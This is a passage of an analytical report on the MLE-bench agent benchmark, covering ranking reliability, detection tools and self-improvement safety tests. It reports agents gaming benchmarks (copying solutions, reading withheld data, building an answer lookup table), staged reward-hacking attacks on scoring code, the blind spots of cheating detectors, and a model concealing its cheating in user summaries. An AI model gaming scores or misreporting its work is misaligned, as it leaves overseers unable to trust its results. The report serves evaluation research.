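MLExpert's reinforcement learning also rewards medals directly. A valid submission below the medal line receives about −0.4, a bronze or silver about 1.0 and a gold about 2.0, with small adjustments for whether the score is improving. This is legitimate training, but part of MLExpert's higher medal rate may reflect skill at passing Kaggle's medal thresholds in particular.

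### How often agents take shortcuts elsewhere

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 other agent benchmarks. They asked whether a high score still required the ability that each benchmark was supposed to measure, a property they call protocol validity. They sorted the possible shortcuts into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the study |
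|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public solution is within reach | An agent finds the original paper and copies its result |
| Hidden state | The agent can reach withheld files or data | An agent reads code written after the problem was fixed |
| Generation mechanism | The way the task was made gives away the answer | The order of the variables reveals cause and effect |
| Interaction feedback | Repeated scores reveal the hidden target | An agent reconstructs the target from its feedback |
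| Evaluation pipeline | The grader credits invalid work | An empty submission receives full marks |

Most of the problems with MLE-bench fit these categories. Winning solutions on the web are an answer source, the four competitions with leaks expose hidden state, and test scores during a run are interaction feedback.

A run counted as positive only if there was evidence that a shortcut existed and had led to undeserved credit. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 331 of 494 runs were positive (67.0%), and on AutoLab, 24 of 36 were (66.7%). No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%. On MLS-Bench Lite, where agents improve parts of machine-learning methods, none of the 139 runs was positive. Excluding Frontier Science, 100 of 1,891 runs were positive (5.3%).

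These rates do not show how common shortcuts are on agent benchmarks in general. For five of the benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious, which inflates the rates. The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. The language model that judged the runs also missed some shortcuts, which lowers the rates. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, it identified 29 of the 38 in which an agent had copied its source, and wrongly flagged two others.

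Taking a shortcut can also raise an agent's score a lot. In the five cases where Shao and colleagues had a fair comparison, the increase was 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose these cases because a comparison was available, so the typical effect may be smaller. The study did not include MLE-bench, whose rate of shortcut use could be close to either extreme. Measuring that rate would require full records of the runs, which the leaderboard does not collect.

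### What the detection tools can catch

OpenAI supplies two tools for finding rule-breaking. In the first, a language model reads an agent's logs and code to check whether the agent wrote its predictions by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to reach unauthorised material. Chan and colleagues used this tool on all their medal-winning runs. It flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning runs by o1-preview with AIDE for handwritten predictions, but human reviewers found that all of these flags were false alarms.

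Missed violations are a greater danger than false alarms, which only waste reviewers' time. Chan and colleagues did not plant any known violations, so their test does not show how many the tool would miss. Log inspection works best when an agent does something visible, such as opening a forbidden web page. It cannot detect what a base model memorized during training, and it may miss a leak that enters through an ordinary data field.

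The second tool, Dolos, looks for copied code. It ignores the names of variables and functions, breaks each program into overlapping sequences of 23 tokens, and calculates the share that two programs have in common. OpenAI's team compared each medal-winning submission with 50 leading Kaggle notebooks for the same competition, and none exceeded the 60% threshold for review.

Dolos can catch an agent that copies a notebook and renames everything in it. But a half-copied program could stay below the threshold, and one that reimplements a winner's strategy in new code might share almost no code with the original. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such borrowing is hard to detect.

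Both tools also depend on developers to supply honest records. MLE-bench's grading reports contain neither logs nor code. Li and colleagues rejected more than 90,000 attempts in their checks on Praxist, but outsiders cannot repeat such screening for most leaderboard entries.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* now requires a full record of every successful attempt. An attempt that exploits a loophole, for example by finding the solution online, scores zero. If the organisers find cheating, they remove the whole submission.

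Preventing access is more reliable than looking for misuse afterwards, but only if the protection covers every route. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) staged attacks on three machine-learning tasks. Some attacks altered the program that calculates or reports the score, and others read the held-out data during training. Both kinds succeeded when the agent could change anything in its workspace. Each defence alone stopped only one kind, but combining defences stopped both.

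## Whether the order holds on other tasks

MLE-bench ranks agents on 75 old Kaggle competitions, but developers who copy a design from the top of its table want it to work on their own problems. Large gaps between agents mostly persist across different sets of Kaggle competitions, though small ones often don't. It is still unclear whether the order holds outside Kaggle, because few researchers have run several of the leading agents on the same non-Kaggle tasks.

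### Easy competitions and hard ones

In OpenAI's early-2026 table, three agents tied exactly in the Low split, with a medal rate of 68.18%. They did very differently in the harder competitions:

| Medals | Low (66 runs) | Medium (114 runs) | High (45 runs) | All (225 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeroo | 45 | 51 | 18 | 114 (50.7%) |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | 45 | 39 | 15 | 99 (44.0%) |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 45 | 24 | 10 | 79 (35.1%) |

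Testing only on the Low split would have shown no difference between Leeroo and R&D-Agent, but Leeroo won twice as many medals in the other 53 competitions.

R&D-Agent may have had worse conditions rather than a worse design. It ran for 12 hours per competition, while the other two agents ran for 24. Its main problem seems to have been failing to finish, as it left no valid file in 90 of its 159 runs in the harder competitions. It won medals in 34 of the remaining 69 runs, or 49%, compared with 43% for Leeroo across all 159 of its runs. Those 69 runs were probably in the easier of these competitions, so the two agents may not be equally good.

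Chan and colleagues suggest the Low split to developers who lack the resources to run the full benchmark. It has 158 GB of data, against 3.3 TB for all 75 competitions. How well it substitutes for the full benchmark depends on how far apart the agents are. Across all 26 entries, the order in the Low split closely matches the order in the 53 harder competitions, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). But those entries range from 5% to 91% in the Low split, and almost any test would separate agents that far apart. Among the eight entries that won between 41 and 45 medals in the Low split, the rank correlation is 0.07, so their order there is almost no help in predicting their order in the harder competitions.

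### Seven competitions, or thirty

Some developers test on even fewer competitions. In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) ran their agent once on each of seven competitions from the Low split. They had sorted the split by how often earlier agents won medals, then sampled two easy, two medium and three hard competitions. EurekAgent won six medals, a rate of 85.71%. The five agents listed below it, whose results come from the public leaderboard, each have a rate of 71.43%, or five out of seven.

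EurekAgent therefore leads by one competition. An agent with a five-in-seven chance of a medal in each competition would win medals in six or more of the seven about 36% of the time. Agents that differ on the whole Low split can also tie on these seven competitions, as the original Famou-Agent (62.1% medal rate on the whole split) and LoongFlow (77.3%) do.

The result is still more impressive than a one-medal lead suggests. In two of the seven competitions, earlier agents had won medals in only 0.4% of attempts, and EurekAgent must have won a medal in at least one of these because it missed only one medal in total. But one of the two is a Tabular Playground competition with a crowded leaderboard, so a medal there would mean less. EurekAgent also receives scores from a hidden evaluator while it works, and Xin and colleagues do not specify in their account of the experiment whether those scores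 came from the test set. If they did, its medals are not comparable with those of agents that did not receive test scores.

OpenAI used a larger subset, MLE-bench-30, in the system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model. The later card for GPT-5.4 describes the 30 as "the most interesting and diverse" competitions among those under 50 GB and 10 hours. AIRA2's developers used the same 30. Low competitions make up 17% of this subset, compared with 29% of the full benchmark, and Medium ones make up 67%, compared with 51%.

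Subtracting each agent's medals on the 30, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues report them, from its total for all 75 gives its results on the other 45. The table leaves out PiEvolve, which has two entries on the official leaderboard:

| Agent | All 75 | MLE-bench-30 | The other 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CobraAgent | 79.1% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.4% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| AIBuildAI | 63.1% | 64.4% | 62.2% |
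| MARS+ | 62.7% | 64.4% | 61.5% |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | 57.8% | 63.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 56.4% | 52.2% | 59.3% |
| MARS | 56.0% | 54.4% | 57.0% |

CobraAgent is first on both sets of competitions, and ML-Master 2.0 and MARS take the last two places on both. Of the four agents in between, AIBuildAI and MARS+ beat Famou-Agent 2.0 and MLEvolve on the 30 competitions but lose to both on the other 45. Both sets of results come from the same runs, so only the choice of competitions can explain the change in order.

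The mix of difficulty explains part of it. Based on its medal rates in the three difficulty splits, MLEvolve would score 59.0% on the 30 competitions, close to its actual 57.8%. The rest depends on which particular competitions OpenAI chose.

### Two years of tuning on the same tasks

Developers have been testing their agents on the same 75 public competitions since October 2024. When they keep a change because it raised the medal rate, they favour whatever suits these competitions in particular.

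Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an agent that are equally good at Kaggle competitions in general. Each version happens to suit these 75 competitions a little better or worse, which shifts its score with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will score 3.7 points higher on these 75 than it would on other competitions. Extra passes over the same competitions would not remove this bias.

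Studies of other public test sets have found less overfitting than one might expect. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and private leaderboards of more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Contestants could tune their entries to the public score throughout a competition, so heavy overfitting would have shown up as worse results on the private data. The study found little evidence of this.

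In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones. They attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder, not to years of tuning models to the old ones.

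Both studies are encouraging for rankings, but they used new examples of a familiar task. Agent developers tune to a collection of tasks, and 75 tasks protect much less against a fit that is due to chance than thousands of test images do. A direct test would run the leading agents, unchanged, on competitions their developers had never used.

### Research benchmarks

Some benchmarks come closer to AI research than Kaggle does. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, took seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, on problems that researchers were still working on. In one, the agent has to make a trained model forget some of its training data without losing its other abilities. Each task comes with working baseline code, and the score measures how much of the distance from that baseline to the best human entry the agent covers:

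score = 100 × (agent − baseline) ÷ (best human − baseline)

A score of 0 matches the baseline, 100 matches the best human, and a negative score means the agent did worse than the baseline. The best of the five base models, an experimental version of Gemini, averaged 9.3. Two-thirds of that came from a single task, predicting rainfall.

These models are now long out of date, so the low scores are a poor guide to current agents. But three of them also appear in OpenAI's first MLE-bench experiments, which allows a rough comparison of the two orders:

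| Base model | MLE-bench medal rate | MLRC-Bench, seven tasks | MLRC-Bench, without the forgetting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6% | −5.2 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0% | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Llama ranks last on MLE-bench and first on MLRC-Bench, but its first place depends on the forgetting task, where Claude scored −94.7 and GPT-4o scored −18.0. Without that task, Llama is last on MLRC-Bench too. The scaffolds and some of the model versions also differ between the two benchmarks, so the comparison is too weak to show whether the order holds.

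The evidence that the order may not hold on other tasks is clearer for scaffolds. AIDE was the best of the three in OpenAI's 2024 experiments and MLAB was the worst. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used MLAB, because their tasks require changes to a larger codebase. AIDE produces a single script and a table of predictions, so it would have needed careful adaptation to compete. *FML-bench* did include AIDE, which did better there than AIRA, although AIRA had done better on MLE-bench. However, *FML-bench* had replaced both agents' code editors.

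More recent results each cover a single MLE-bench agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. When the researchers read the solution code, they found integrity problems in five of the 11. In a task on financial questions, for example, the agent had downloaded the answers, built a lookup table and scored a perfect 1.0.

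The other six successes held up. Four were on predicting molecular properties, where AIRA2 improved on the published results by 8% to 29%. The other two were on forecasting rideshare data and working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. AIRA2 succeeded mostly by combining several models and tuning them carefully, which its developers describe as typical of Kaggle rather than a fundamental breakthrough. So Kaggle skills can carry over to a research task, at least when the task comes with data and a metric.

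Chen and colleagues, who built Pro² Agent, tested it on both MLE-bench and PostTrainBench, where agents improve existing language models by training them further. Pro² Agent had 24 hours on an A100, while the published PostTrainBench entries had ten hours on an H100, a faster processor, so the budgets were unequal there too. EurekAgent also did well on a different kind of task. It wrote a program for a graphics processor that ran 4.3% faster than the best human entry.

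These results make it likely that a strong MLE-bench agent can do other technical work, but they do not show that the first-placed agent would do it better than the fifth. Testing that would require running several leading agents on the same research tasks, with the same base model and budget.

### Agents at work in industry

Companies have begun to use such agents on their own products. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a campaign at Meta to improve the model that ranks search suggestions when someone taps a search bar. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas and chose about seven changes, and the system trained a separate version of the ranking model for each change on 64 GPUs. In 31 days it completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes. The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, 200 times as many as one pass over MLE-bench in the default setup.

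The final model then served real users for more than a week in a controlled test. It raised search volume by 0.23%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.38%. The gain is small, but the system handles more than a billion requests a day. The new model also made the page slower to appear.

The live test is much better evidence than the 325 accepted changes. The system accepted a change if it beat a control run from the same round by at least 0.0005 on an offline measure of error. Meta's team set that threshold at the average difference between past control runs. If those differences follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The actual acceptance rate was 29.6%, so many of the accepted changes may have done nothing. The system also compared all its candidates on the same evaluation data, which is another form of tuning to a fixed test.

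Engineers made some of the most important decisions themselves. An earlier version of the agent had worked towards an offline measure that gave too much credit for predicting obvious searches, and its gains did not reliably carry over to users. The engineers replaced that measure with a new one:

objective = 0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting what users do afterwards

Li and colleagues also redirected the earlier agent after it failed eight times in a row to improve the training procedure. They conclude that the design of the loop matters more than the base model, but their results cannot support that comparison because they tested only one base model.

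*Verify, Don't Trust* (2026), like *MLE Agents*, reports a live improvement, in this case from agent-assisted work on a system that finds videos for users. In a randomized test, the new model raised the main online measure by 0.66%, and the company made it the default. The offline experiments also show why a single metric can mislead. Among four settings for one part of the training, the one with the best click score reduced a secondary measure by 1.23 points.

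Like the research benchmarks, these studies provide little evidence about the MLE-bench order. Meta tested its own agent and did not compare it with agents from the leaderboard. A fair industrial comparison would be expensive because every agent would need a similar amount of computing and its own live test.

### What Kaggle tasks leave out

As Jin and colleagues describe, a Kaggle competition supplies a task description, data, a metric, a computing environment and a submission format. The agent still has to understand the data, design a way to validate its models, and find and fix its own mistakes. That is a substantial part of machine-learning engineering, but somebody else has already done much of the rest. At Meta, most of that work fell to the engineers:

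| Part of the work | On MLE-bench | In Meta's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a problem worth solving | Kaggle's organisers | Engineers |
| Choosing the metric | Kaggle's organisers | Engineers, who had to replace their first choice |
| Proposing and testing changes | The agent | The agent, with some ideas from engineers |
| Weighing accuracy against speed | Does not affect the medal | Engineers |
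| Checking the effect on users | Not part of the task | Engineers, in a live test |

The clearest gap is that MLE-bench does not test the choice of metric. Each competition sets the metric, and the goal is by definition to score better on it. Meta's first agent improved its metric, but the engineers still had to discover that the metric was wrong. Two agents with the same medal rate could differ greatly in their ability to notice such a mistake, and no Kaggle competition would reveal the difference.

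AI research also involves choosing between very different approaches. OpenAI tested this in July 2026 with a shorter version of PostTrainBench. GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did better than GPT-5.5 but often relied on a narrow set of strategies. They could not yet reliably plan and carry out a full training programme across different models and goals.

### Medal rates in OpenAI's safety framework

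OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the company equates with the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. In March 2026, OpenAI used three tests to judge that GPT-5.4 Thinking was below this threshold. The first measured the share of MLE-bench-30 attempts that earned at least a bronze medal. The second used changes to OpenAI's own code, and the third used 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

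GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better on MLE-bench-30 than the models OpenAI compared it with. On the 20 internal problems, the older GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest, at 8.33%. OpenAI later found that some of those problems were impossible under the test conditions, which partly explains the low scores. Still, OpenAI did not treat a strong medal rate as enough to reach the High threshold.

OpenAI changed its tests and stopped using medals with GPT-5.6 in July. The new MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems. It keeps the most informative tasks from the original and replaces the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026. An agent may submit up to three times and see its test score each time, which would break the rules of the original benchmark. Each solution's score is the percentage of strong reference solutions it beats, which OpenAI produces using extra compute. A score of 60 means the solution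 beat 60% of them, and it can't be converted into a medal rate.

The revised benchmark could also help measure the effect of two years of tuning. If OpenAI published separate scores for the old and new problems, outsiders could see whether the same models lead on both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still includes MLE-Bench Revised as one of five tests of AI self-improvement. In the other four, the model debugs real research experiments, writes fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speeds up the training of a small language model, and improves existing models by further training. Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks, below OpenAI's threshold for that test, and OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached the High level overall.

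Scaffolds still matter when laboratories test a model's safety. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because a different scaffold or more time might reveal abilities that its tests missed. A weak scaffold or a small budget can make a model look safer than it is, so laboratories have good reason to find out which scaffolds work best on research tasks as well as on Kaggle.

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses machine-learning tasks to test honesty instead of skill. In its ImpossibleMLEBench, it tells models to aim for impossibly good scores and checks whether they cheat. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating in its summaries for the user, although it had called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning.
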